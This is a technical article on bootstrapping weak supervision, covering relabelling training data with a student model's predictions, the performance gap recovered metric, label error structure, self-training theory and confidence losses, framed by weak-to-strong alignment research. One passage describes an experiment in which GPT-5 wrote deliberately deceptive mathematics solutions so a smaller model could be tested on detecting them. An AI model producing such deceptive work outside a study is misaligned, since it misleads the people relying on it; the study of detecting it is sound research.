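# Bootstrapping weak supervision: relabelling training data with a student model's own predictions

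## Weak labels, stronger students and the idea of relabelling

Bootstrapping weak supervision is a family of machine-learning procedures that use a model's own predictions to revise the labels it learned from. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "positive" for a film review or the best move for a chess position. The process starts with a supervisor, a model or a person whose labels contain mistakes. A more capable model, the student, trains on those labels. Its predictions then replace or adjust some of the labels, which is called relabelling, and training continues with the same model or a larger one.

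In most machine learning, the labels come from people who know the answers, but sometimes people must judge work that they cannot fully check. Developers of AI assistants rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the kinds of output that they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so any label would be partly a guess. OpenAI's post announcing the research, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls people in that position "weak supervisors".

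A student trained on such labels could learn to reproduce them, mistakes included, because that is what the training rewards. But a large pretrained model has already learned a good deal about many tasks from its training text, and the labels may do little more than indicate which task to perform. In that case the student can be right where its supervisor was wrong. Relabelling depends on this happening at least some of the time, because a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would produce the same labels it was trained on.

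### The three-model experiment

Measuring any of this requires correct answers, which are missing in the situation of interest. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a small model in place of the human and chose tasks with known answers: 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer. They trained three models for each task.

The supervisor is a small pretrained model that the researchers fine-tune (train further) on ground truth, meaning the correct labels. Its predictions on new examples are the weak labels. The student is a larger pretrained model that they fine-tune on the weak labels alone. They also fine-tune another copy of the larger pretrained model on ground truth. This third model's accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how accurate the student could be if its labels had no mistakes. The researchers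 score all three models against ground truth on a separate test set.

The supervisor never labels the examples it trained on. For the language tasks, the researchers cut each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. In chess they used 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing. They separated the data because a model can memorise answers it has already seen. Its labels on those examples would then be partly copies of the ground truth, and more accurate than its real ability allows. Related examples can leak answers in the same way, so the team kept questions that shared a passage or a premise in the same half. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also has the strong model learn from a fresh dataset in which the weak model's output replaces every true label.

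Burns and colleagues used small models in place of human supervisors, and they name two differences that probably make the results look better than they would with people. Future models will likely be very good at predicting what people would say, because they are trained on so much human writing, whereas the students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models. Copying the supervisor may therefore be a bigger danger with human labels. The students had also been trained on text in which people solve many of the test tasks well. Abilities beyond the human level would have no such examples and could be harder to bring out.

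### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for the experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72%, and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 12 points out of a possible 30, so PGR is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor, 1 when it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels, and negative when it does worse than its supervisor.

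Burns and colleagues found that when students were simply fine-tuned on weak labels, PGR on the language tasks stayed above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On the ChatGPT preference data, it was usually around 0.1. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but a large part of the gap remained. Relabelling is one attempt to close more of it.

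A student with a higher PGR can still be the less accurate classifier. In an image-recognition version of the experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the students were simple classifiers built on two networks trained on unlabelled images. One student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The other reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. PGR measures how far the weak labels moved a particular model from the supervisor's accuracy towards that model's own ceiling, so accuracy is the better basis for choosing between two models.

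The ratio also becomes unstable when the supervisor and ceiling scores are close. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, one point of noise in the student's test score moves PGR by 0.5. Nobody can calculate PGR outside an experiment, because every term requires ground truth.

### What a weak label contains

A hard label is a single answer, while a soft label gives a probability for each possible answer. Suppose a supervisor gives the review "not the disaster I was expecting" a 0.55 probability of being positive and a 0.45 probability of being negative. The soft label keeps both numbers, but the hard label is just "positive", the same target the student would get for a rave review. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and the preference data. For chess, where the model writes out a move, they used the supervisor's most probable move as a hard label.

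Converting a soft label to a hard one discards the supervisor's uncertainty, and relabelling can discard the student's in the same way. If a student gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 and the new label records it as 1, the label is more certain than the prediction even though there is no new evidence.

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Suppose two supervisors each mislabel 200 of 1,000 reviews. The first makes random mistakes, so nothing about a review predicts whether its label is wrong. A student could reproduce these errors only by memorising them one at a time, while the 800 correct labels all fit the same rule. The second takes sarcasm literally and marks all 200 sarcastic reviews as positive. This is a systematic error, which means it has a pattern that a student can learn. A student that also takes sarcasm literally fits these labels better than one that reads the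 reviews correctly.

Burns and colleagues tested the difference by building sets of artificial weak labels, each with the same error rate as a real small model's labels. They started from ground truth and flipped labels, at random in one set and on the longest examples in another. Results varied widely between sets. Students quickly learned the length pattern, while with random flips their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

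The contrast was starker in a simpler experiment on science questions. Both supervisor and student were linear classifiers, and the student could use every feature available to the supervisor, so it could reproduce the supervisor's behaviour exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor's accuracy. When trained instead on equally inaccurate labels with only random errors, it was far more accurate than those labels.

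Labels from real models fall between these cases. Students trained on them often generalized well at first and then started to learn the weak model's errors. Whether an error is systematic also depends partly on the student, because one model may easily learn a pattern that another cannot represent. An estimate that about 80% of the labels are correct therefore leaves out much of what someone planning to relabel needs to know.

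### Three procedures called bootstrapping

The word "bootstrapping" refers to at least three ways of relabelling. Burns and colleagues use it for two of them, a sequence of models and a loss function.

Target mixing happens inside a single training run. The target for each example is a weighted average of the weak label and the student's current prediction:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's prediction

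Suppose the weak label gives "positive" a probability of 0.3, the student's prediction of "positive" is hardened to 1, and the two are weighted equally (α = 0.5). The target is then 0.65, so an example the supervisor labelled as probably negative now counts as mildly positive. The weak label stays in the dataset, but the target changes with the student's predictions. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues works this way.

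In self-training in rounds, the student finishes training and then labels the dataset, and a model of the same size trains on the new labels. The operator can repeat this as often as seems useful. Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start*, make the same distinction in speech recognition between older methods, which use a finished model to regenerate labels for training a new one, and newer methods, which take labels from a very recent version of the model still in training.

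In a chain of models of increasing size, each model labels training data for the next larger one. The hope is that several small increases in size lose less performance than one large increase, and this was the case on chess puzzles.

The procedures differ in how long the original labels keep their influence. In target mixing, the weak label contributes to the target at every step as long as α is below 1. In the other two, models after the first may be trained without any of the supervisor's labels unless the operator keeps some. A mistake that the first student copied from the supervisor is then passed to the next model as an ordinary label, with nothing to show where it came from.

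The terms "bootstrapping" and "systematic error" can be confusing because they have other meanings elsewhere. In statistics, bootstrapping means drawing many random samples, with replacement, from one dataset and recalculating an estimate on each to see how much it varies. It does not involve relabelling. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses self-training in rounds for linear regression and uses "systematic error" to mean the loss of real signal as each model fits the previous model's predictions. This loss would occur even if the supervisor's original mistakes were purely random.

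### From self-taught machines to aligning models in steps

The idea of a machine that learns from its own answers is about sixty years old. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, studied a machine for detecting an unknown pattern in noise. When a teacher supplied the correct answers, the machine converged to the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher's answers with the machine's own output. This version did not converge to the best possible detector, but by his analysis it would perform almost as well in any practical case.

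Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the idea to words with two meanings. One example was "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in a body of text. He labelled occurrences near the word "life" as living plants and those near "manufacturing" as factories, which gave him 82 and 106 labelled examples and left 98% unlabelled. A classifier trained on this small set then labelled the rest. Yarowsky kept the labels it assigned with a probability above a threshold, retrained on the enlarged set, and repeated the cycle until the labels stopped changing. Accuracy across his tests exceeded 96%.

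The procedure could revise its starting labels. In the final list of clues for "plant", phrases such as "plant growth" and "assembly plant" had displaced the two seed words from the top. Yarowsky noted that a misleading seed could even end up as evidence for the other meaning, provided most seeds were sound. That condition is a version of the distinction between scattered and patterned mistakes.

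*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) gave the method a very simple form for neural networks. The network takes its most probable class for each unlabelled example as a hard label and trains on it as if it were true. It recalculates these pseudo-labels at every weight update, while their influence on training rises gradually from zero. On handwritten digits with only 100 labelled examples, the error rate fell from 21.9% to 16.2%. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a general recipe much like Yarowsky's: label the unlabelled examples on which the classifier is sufficiently confident, add them to the labelled set, and train a new classifier.

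Most of this work assumes a small set of correct labels that stays fixed while the model labels the remaining data. In the weak-supervision problem, any label may be wrong. The student is also much more capable than its teacher, which was rarely the case in the older research.

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, came to bootstrapping through a different question. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked who could oversee a very intelligent machine. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, on the website Arbital, he answered that a weak agent that thinks for a long time could oversee a slightly smarter agent, which could then help to oversee one slightly smarter again. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever took charge of a new team at OpenAI with a related plan. OpenAI gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured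 by then, according to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI that does alignment research at a human level and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

Burns and colleagues cite both proposals as the inspiration for their chain of models, but it tests only part of Christiano's idea. His overseer gets extra time to think, and a person who can consult the new assistant remains involved at every step. In the chain, each model just predicts answers, and the next model trains on them.

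## When a student's labels are better than the ones it learned from

Relabelling corrects some wrong labels and spoils some right ones, so its value depends on the balance between the two. On a task with two possible answers, three numbers determine the result of a round: the share of labels that are right to begin with (a), the share of the wrong labels that the student corrects (c), and the share of the right labels that it spoils (s). The share of right labels afterwards is:

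new share = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Suppose 70 of 100 training labels are right, and the student corrects 40% of the wrong ones but replaces 10% of the right ones with wrong labels. Then 63 of the right labels stay right and 12 of the 30 wrong ones become right, so 75 labels are right after relabelling.

### The break-even point

A round improves the labels only if (1 − a)c is larger than as. Put another way:

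c/s > a/(1 − a)

When 70% of the original labels are right, there are 7 right labels for every 3 wrong ones. So c, the share of wrong labels the student corrects, must be more than 2.33 times s, the share of right labels it spoils, for accuracy to improve. This threshold rises to 9 times s at 90% accuracy and 19 times s at 95%. A student that changes right and wrong labels at the same rate lowers accuracy whenever more than half the labels are right. For example, if c and s are both 0.05, accuracy drops from 70% to 68%.

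When there are only two possible answers and the student disagrees with a label, exactly one of them is right. Relabelling therefore helps if the student is right in more than half of the disagreements. In the first example, the student changes 19 of 100 labels, and 12 of those changes are correct. With more than two possible answers, the student and the label can both be wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy.

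If c and s stayed at 0.40 and 0.10, a second round would raise accuracy from 75% to 77.5%. Further rounds would bring it closer to c/(c + s), or 80%, where corrections and new mistakes cancel out.

But c normally falls after the first round, because the remaining errors are mostly ones the student has learned. Suppose 15 of the original 30 wrong labels are scattered mistakes, of which the student corrects 80%, and the other 15 follow a pattern it has learned, so it corrects none of them. Overall, c is still 0.40. After the round, 25 labels are wrong: 15 patterned mistakes, 3 scattered ones and 7 that the student introduced. A second student of the same kind may correct most of the 3 scattered mistakes, but there is no reason to expect it to correct the other 22. Its c is then about 0.10, and if it still spoils 10% of the right labels, accuracy falls from 75% back to 70%. It will probably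 spoil fewer, since the labels now match the predictions of a very similar model, but the second round helps only if the student spoils less than about 3% of the right labels.

### Equal error rates, different errors

The value of c depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, as Burns and colleagues showed in experiments with equally inaccurate labels. Their experiment with linear classifiers and science questions used a mid-sized language model to turn each question into a long list of numbers, called features. Each supervisor used only the first part of the list, while the student used all of it. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and then gave hard labels to another 13,000.

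Students in this set-up agreed with their supervisors on considerably more test questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied some of the supervisors' errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, which the researchers attribute to the limited amount of data and a mild penalty on large weights in the student's training.

The researchers then combined errors that the student could reproduce with random ones, by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. A student trained on the result was roughly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It had corrected most of the flipped labels (c in the arithmetic above was high) but kept the supervisor's own mistakes (c was close to zero).

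For the fine-tuned language models, Burns and colleagues also made three kinds of label sets by flipping labels on the shortest examples, on those where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confident and correct. Results differed so much between sets that a test with random label noise is a poor guide to what will happen with a real supervisor.

Another experiment made the supervisor's labels easier to copy without changing their accuracy. The researchers added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's opinion, "correct" or "incorrect", and asking for the student's own. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046 (±0.108). The student was as capable as before, but it could now match the labels by repeating the opinion in the prompt. Anything in the training inputs that gives away the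 supervisor's answer, such as a reviewer's comment left in the text, could have a similar effect.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though all were trained to match the labels. This is encouraging for relabelling, though human errors may be easier to copy. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that just fits its supervisor's labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly. Any improvement on the supervisor therefore depends on something that stops the student from fitting the errors.

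### Correcting a label from its neighbours

Similarity between examples may be one reason a student can correct the labels it learned from. If a photo of a dog has the label "cat" but hundreds of nearly identical photos have the label "dog", a student that treats similar photos alike will probably call it a dog. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem based on this idea, about training on a model's own predicted labels, in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*.

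Two examples count as neighbours if small changes to each, such as cropping an image or slightly altering its pixels, can make them identical. The first assumption, expansion, concerns any sufficiently small group of examples that truly belong to one class. The group and its neighbours together must cover at least k times as much of the class as the group alone, where k is greater than 1. The second assumption, separation, is that examples from different classes are rarely neighbours.

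Suppose 10% of the dog photos are mislabelled "cat" and k is 4. The mislabelled photos and their neighbours then make up at least 40% of the class, so at least 30% of the class are neighbours with correct labels. Training rewards the student for fitting the labels and penalises it for giving different answers to neighbouring photos. If the student predicts "cat" for only the mislabelled photos, its answers differ wherever those photos border on correctly labelled ones. If it also predicts "cat" for the neighbours, it gets more correct labels wrong than there are mislabelled photos. Predicting "dog" for all of them gives the lowest total penalty. Wei and colleagues prove that, under the two assumptions, a student trained this way removes errors from the labels and reaches high accuracy on the true classes.

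The theorem fits the earlier results on error structure. Random mistakes are surrounded by correct labels, but a systematic error can affect a whole neighbourhood of similar examples. If a supervisor labels every sarcastic review as positive, and a sarcastic review's nearest neighbours are also sarcastic, there are few correct labels nearby to help the student correct the error.

The theorem also depends on the penalty for inconsistent answers, which ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels does not include. Burns and colleagues added one by having the student rephrase its inputs and penalising it for answering the two versions differently, but they found no improvement on the language datasets they tested. These runs were preliminary and not tuned much, so they are only weak evidence against the theory, but they show that a consistency penalty does not guarantee a gain on text.

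Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) adapted the expansion argument to strong students with weak supervisors. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that this version explains correction only through underfitting, where the student never fits the wrong labels. Large networks can also fit wrong labels on their training examples and still label new examples correctly, which researchers call benign overfitting. A student that has memorised its training labels will reproduce the wrong ones when it relabels the same examples, so its c on those examples is zero however well it does on new ones.

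Xue and colleagues trace the cause to the two models' representations, the internal numbers with which a model encodes an input. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to these numbers. In their analysis, the harmful errors involve distinctions that the student represents well and the supervisor does not. For example, a supervisor that cannot detect sarcasm mislabels sarcastic reviews as positive. A student that can detect sarcasm can learn the rule "sarcastic means positive", while a student with no representation of sarcasm could not. A more capable student can therefore copy some errors more easily, which complicates the finding that larger students copied less.

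### Denoising and signal forgetting

Repeated rounds raise another problem, because errors can pass from each model to the next. Wu and colleagues calculated how the benefits and losses accumulate in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The first model trains on labels with random noise. In each later round, the current model labels a fresh set of inputs, and a new model trains on those labels alone.

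The analysis assumes that there are more features (p) than training examples (n). Many sets of weights then fit the labels perfectly, and the procedure chooses the one with the smallest weights. The new model keeps the part of the old model that affects predictions on the new inputs and sets the rest to zero. This removes some noise, which helps, but also some of the true pattern. If there are at least as many examples as features, the new model recovers the old one exactly, so relabelling changes nothing.

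In the simplest case, the inputs vary strongly in one direction, with variance v, and have variance 1 in every other direction. The correct answer depends only on the strong direction, with weight r. The noise in the original labels has variance σ², and τ stands for p/n − 1. As the numbers of features and examples grow, the average squared error after t rounds approaches B(t) + V(t), where:

B(t) = r²v × [1 − (v/(v + τ))^(t+1)]²

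V(t) = V(t−1)/(1 + τ) + τr²v^(2t+1)/(v + τ)^(2t+2)

V(0) = σ²/τ + τr²v/(v + τ)²

B is the error from forgetting the true pattern, and it grows with every round. V is the error from the original noise and from the random choice of inputs, and it eventually shrinks to nothing. Wu and colleagues give no formula for the best number of rounds. One has to calculate the sum for each t and pick the smallest. With twice as many features as examples (τ = 1), v = 25, r = 1 and σ² = 1, the results are:

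| Rounds of relabelling | Forgetting, B | Noise, V | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

Two rounds are best here. If the noise variance is four times as large, three are best, because there is more noise to remove before the harm from forgetting outweighs the benefit of another round.

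Weak patterns disappear first. Each fit keeps a fraction v/(v + τ) of the pattern in a given direction. With τ = 1, that is 96% for a strong pattern with v = 25, but only 67% for a weak one with v = 2. After the initial fit and two rounds of relabelling, 89% of the strong pattern and 30% of the weak one remain. If the same holds for classification, relabelling could improve average accuracy while losing a subtle distinction that matters in a few cases.

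Wu and colleagues looked for the same curve in a ResNet-50 image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They corrupted a share of the first model's labels at random, and in each round they trained a new network from scratch on 10,000 fresh images. With 40% of the labels corrupted, test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0% by the end of the fourth and final round. With 80% corrupted, error was still falling when the experiment ended.

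Every error in these experiments was random, which is the most favourable case for relabelling. The formula has no term for a supervisor's systematic error. A consistent mistake resembles part of the pattern the student is learning, so if the mistake lies in a strong direction, repeated rounds of relabelling will preserve it.

### Coherence with what the student already knows

The models in Wu and colleagues' analysis are trained from scratch in each round, whereas a pretrained student can compare the labels with what it learned in pretraining. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use this prior knowledge to explain how a language model can become more accurate by training on, or simply rereading, its own answers. They propose that such methods search for answers that fit together.

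The coherence of a set of answers is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each answer when it sees the questions in some order, along with the earlier answers. This sum equals the log probability of the whole set. In theory the order doesn't affect the result, but in a real language model it makes some difference, and the size of the resulting error is an open question.

The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most likely answer to each question. In the paper's example, a model predicts which sauce someone uses on burgers and on fries. The most likely answers are mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 35% each, while mayonnaise has 30% for each food. But people who like mayonnaise use it on both foods, so that combination has a joint probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Similarly, a student might replace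 a label that looks plausible on its own because it conflicts with the student's answers to related questions.

Qiu and colleagues look for coherent answers by repeatedly picking one question and sampling a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. They show that debate between two copies of a model is a case of this procedure, and that internal coherence maximization, a method that searches for labels that predict one another, optimizes a close variant of the same objective. Their result for bootstrapping is weaker. They analyse a simple version in which the model answers questions one after another and never revises an answer. This version approximates the theory only when the model samples sets of answers roughly in proportion to their probability, not when it searches for the single most coherent set. The model also starts from its own answers, so there is no weak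 supervisor whose mistakes it could learn.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy in bad cases. The bound is highest when the probabilities of the model used to measure coherence are as close as possible to the true distribution of answers, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice. They add that raising a lower bound does not make a method the best in practice, and they have not compared theirs with alternatives. They also assume access to some correct labels. Their explanation of why coherence should work without an explicit reward for matching those labels is a conjecture.

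A related bound in the paper is too loose to be of much practical use. With 1,000 questions, 1,000 correct labels, and a model that gives each correct answer a probability of about 93% after seeing the earlier ones, the bound guarantees an accuracy of only about 36% at 95% confidence, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The theory is more helpful for knowing what to look for than for predicting how accurate the labels will be.

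Qiu and colleagues tested their procedure on school mathematics problems with a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. With the best setting, accuracy on the problems it was relabelling rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. On separate problems it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the answer key, and the highest of 40 noisy scores is partly luck. When each new answer depended only on the latest set, some runs collapsed into a narrow range of answers. The researchers reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt.

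One objection is that a set of labels can be coherent and false. Labels that follow the simple rule "sarcastic reviews are positive", for example, are easy to predict from one another. Qiu and colleagues reply that the rule must also be consistent with everything a pretrained model learned from its training text, where sarcasm usually signals disapproval. They acknowledge that this may not always identify the correct labels. The reply is strongest for errors that contradict common knowledge and weakest for misconceptions that are widespread in the training text, which the student may share with a human supervisor.

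One experiment supports the idea that coherence can expose falsehood. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and a far smaller model scored them. The smaller model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each solution alone, but the honest ones scored higher on how much the solutions in a group supported one another. Since GPT-5 was asked to deceive, the result may not apply to a supervisor's honest mistakes.

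### Checks before a run

The break-even condition is the easiest to test if someone can find the right answers for a small sample. The operator trains one student, has it label examples outside its training set, and checks a random selection of its disagreements with the supervisor. On a two-answer task, the operator can skip examples where they agree, because relabelling will not change them. If the student is right in 63 of 100 disagreements, the true share probably lies between about 53% and 73%, which favours relabelling because it is more than half. The estimate applies only to that round, since the share will be different in the next.

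The same sample gives some idea of whether the errors are systematic. If the student's wrong changes and the supervisor's wrong labels cluster in one topic or style, an average over all the disagreements will hide how common they are there. Errors that the student and supervisor share are not disagreements, so finding them requires a second random sample from the cases where the two agree.

Expansion is much harder to verify because it is a property of all possible examples. It does not hold within a finite training set, where the examples are too far apart to be neighbours. To address this, Wei and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator that can produce endless variations. They searched its whole range of output for correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images, and found them much closer than the nearest of 100,000 generated training images. This makes the assumption plausible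 for images like these but does not establish it for a new task. An operator without any correct labels can still check whether the student gives the same answer to slightly altered versions of an input. A person can also read some of the altered versions to confirm that the right answer has not changed.

Xue and colleagues derive a score for choosing a student that requires no labels for the task, only the supervisor's and student's representations. The score correlated strongly with the students' results across eight datasets, in tests with 150 small transformers and 52 large language models. Computing it requires access to both models' internals, so it has no direct equivalent when the supervisor is a person.

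Wu and colleagues' formula requires the strength of the true pattern and the amount of noise, which an operator usually won't know. They also show how to estimate the error after each round from the original noisy labels, and prove that the estimate becomes accurate as the dataset grows. The proof covers only linear regression with independent random noise, so an operator fine-tuning a language model has to find the number of rounds by trial and measurement.

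The coherence theory requires a model close to the true distribution of answers. Nobody can measure that distance directly, but a set of trusted answers is enough to rank two models. Judging by that sample, the closer model is the one that gives the whole set a higher probability. A handful of easy questions would be a poor basis for the choice, because the labels that most need correcting are usually on hard questions.

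## Mixing the student's predictions into the training target

In target mixing, the target is a weighted average of the weak label and the student's current prediction, with weight α on the prediction. At each step, the training program calculates this target for a small batch of examples, then adjusts the student to bring its predictions closer to the target.

The usual penalty for missing the target is cross-entropy, which is the negative sum, over all possible answers, of the target probability times the logarithm of the student's probability. On a two-answer task, each training step pushes the student's score for an example in proportion to the target minus the prediction. If the weak label gives "positive" a probability of 0.35 and the student gives it 0.8, ordinary training pushes the student down with a strength of 0.45. Mixing moves the target, so it can weaken or reverse this push.

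### Soft and hard bootstrapping

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, proposed two versions of this for image recognition, where labels are often wrong, subjective or missing. Write t for the label's probability of an answer, q for the network's probability, and z for the hardened prediction, which is 1 for the network's most probable answer and 0 for all others. Summing over the possible answers, the losses are:

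soft loss = −Σ [(1 − α)t + αq] log q

hard loss = −Σ [(1 − α)t + αz] log q

The paper itself uses β for the label's weight, which is 1 − α in this notation.

The soft loss encourages confident predictions because its second part equals α times the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. Training can therefore lower the loss by raising the probability of whichever answer is already most likely. This happens only if the program accounts for the target changing with the prediction when it calculates the adjustment to the network. If the program treats the soft target as fixed, the adjustment becomes (1 − α)(t − q), which has the same direction as in ordinary training but is smaller, so the method in effect only lowers the learning rate.

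The hard loss mixes the network's own top answer into the training target. When that answer matches the label, the target is just the label. When it differs, the target is split between the two. Reed and colleagues found that α = 0.2 worked best for the hard loss on handwritten digits. At this setting the label keeps 80% of the target, so mixing never reverses the label but does reduce the penalty for predicting a different answer.

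In the digit experiment, the researchers used a fixed scheme to swap some digits' labels for others in a random share of the training examples. Training with the hard loss gave far higher accuracy than ordinary training, while the soft loss, with α = 0.05, gave only slightly higher accuracy. For both losses, they started from a network already trained on the labels in the ordinary way. On photos of faces showing seven emotions, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.8% with the hard loss and to 85.6% with the soft loss.

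The largest gain came when labels were missing. In a test of finding people in photos where annotators had not marked everyone, the hard loss raised average precision, a score that combines finding real people with avoiding false alarms, from 30.9% to 44.6%. But an existing rule that ignored the penalty on the network's four most confident detections reached 44.1%. On a broader test with 200 kinds of object, the score rose only from 39.8% to 40.3%. Reed and colleagues also warned that a network that discounts its labels too heavily could become a "delusional agent".

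### A separate weight for each example

A single α weights correct and wrong labels equally. In *Learning to Bootstrap for Combating Label Noise*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that this does not stop a network from fitting wrong labels. They also found that the best α depends on how many labels are wrong, which an operator may not know. On CIFAR-10 with random label noise, hard bootstrapping with α = 0.2 was less accurate than ordinary training at all four noise levels they tried. With half the labels corrupted, it scored 79.2% against 81.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photos with a hundred classes, it was one or two percentage points more accurate.

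L2B gives every example two weights, one for the loss against its label and one for the loss against the class the network predicts. It sets these weights using a small set of correctly labelled examples, which in the CIFAR tests had 1,000 images, compared with 50,000 for training. At each step, L2B works out how learning from each target, the label or the predicted class, would change the loss on this small set. The more a target would reduce that loss, the more weight it gets, and a target that would increase the loss gets none. L2B then rescales the weights and updates the network.

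For example, suppose a photo of a dog has the label "cat" and the network predicts "dog". Learning "dog" from this photo should also help with the trusted photos of dogs, so the prediction gets most of the weight. If both answers are wrong, both weights can be close to zero, because they do not have to add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this freedom matters on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels corrupted:

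| What the network learns from | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels, all with equal weight | 49.2% |
| Predictions only, with learned weights | 47.1% |
| Labels only, with learned weights | 57.5% |
| Both, with weights adding up to 1 | 59.1% |
| Both, with unrestricted weights | 67.3% |

Training on predictions alone was worse than ignoring the label noise, which the researchers attribute to the network reinforcing its own early mistakes. Much of L2B's advantage comes from being able to lower the weight of a whole example, as well as from choosing between the given label and the network's prediction.

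The comparison with ordinary training favours L2B because L2B had 1,000 correct labels to work with. The best rival method with access to the same images reached 62.1%. All these figures come from each method's best pass through the data, which no one could identify without correct labels to check against. For weak supervision, the trusted set is the harder requirement to meet. If people can provide correct labels only for easy examples, the learned weights will favour whatever helps on easy examples.

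*LiNC* (2026) also gives each example its own trust value. The target ranges from the original label at full trust to the model's soft prediction at zero trust. The formula blocks the gradient through that prediction, treating it as a constant. If it does this when updating the model as well as the trust values, low trust reduces the example's effect on the model rather than pushing the model towards its own prediction, for the same reason as in soft bootstrapping above.

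### The auxiliary confidence loss, step by step

Burns and colleagues adapted hard bootstrapping to students with weak supervisors. Their auxiliary confidence loss has two equivalent forms. With CE(target) for the cross-entropy between a target and the student's prediction, they are:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(weak label) + α × CE(hardened prediction)

loss = CE((1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened prediction)

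The two forms are equal because cross-entropy is linear in the target probabilities, so averaging the two penalties gives the same result as averaging the two targets. Adding a reward for confidence to ordinary training, as the first form does, therefore amounts to relabelling the data.

For each batch of 32 examples, the student predicts the probability that each answer is "positive". The program then picks a threshold that exactly half of these probabilities exceed, and hardens those above it to 1 and those below it to 0. The threshold is often not 0.5. If the student gives 24 of the 32 examples a probability above 0.5, only the 16 highest become 1, so an example at 0.6 may become 0.

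The weight α rises linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, and then stays constant. At the start, the student has barely learned which task the labels describe, so its predictions would make poor targets. Reed and colleagues had suggested a weight that changes over time for future work.

If the weak label is again 0.35 and the student predicts 0.8, which is above the threshold, the target at the full weight of 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8375. Ordinary training would have pushed the student's prediction down with a strength of 0.45, but the new target pushes it up with a strength of about 0.04. The target for this example passes 0.5 when α reaches 0.23, about 6% of the way through training. If the student's prediction had been below the threshold, the final target would have been 0.0875.

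These weights give the student's predictions much more influence on the target than Reed and colleagues did. Once α is 0.75, the target is at least 0.75 for every example above the threshold and at most 0.25 for every example below it, whatever the weak label. A weak label can then no longer directly reverse the student's prediction, but it can still slightly raise or lower the student's probability, which may be enough to move an example near the threshold into the other half of the batch.

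### Results on 22 language tasks

The confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. On many of the datasets, the largest students came close to their ceiling even with the smallest supervisors. GPT-4 trained with a supervisor at about GPT-2's level performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. The students also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

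Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with ordinary training. The loss also helped little, or did some harm, when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. The break-even condition may explain this. At these weights the target ends up favouring the student's answer in nearly every disagreement, so on a two-answer task the student needs to be right in more than half of them, and a student only slightly more capable than its supervisor may not be right that often.

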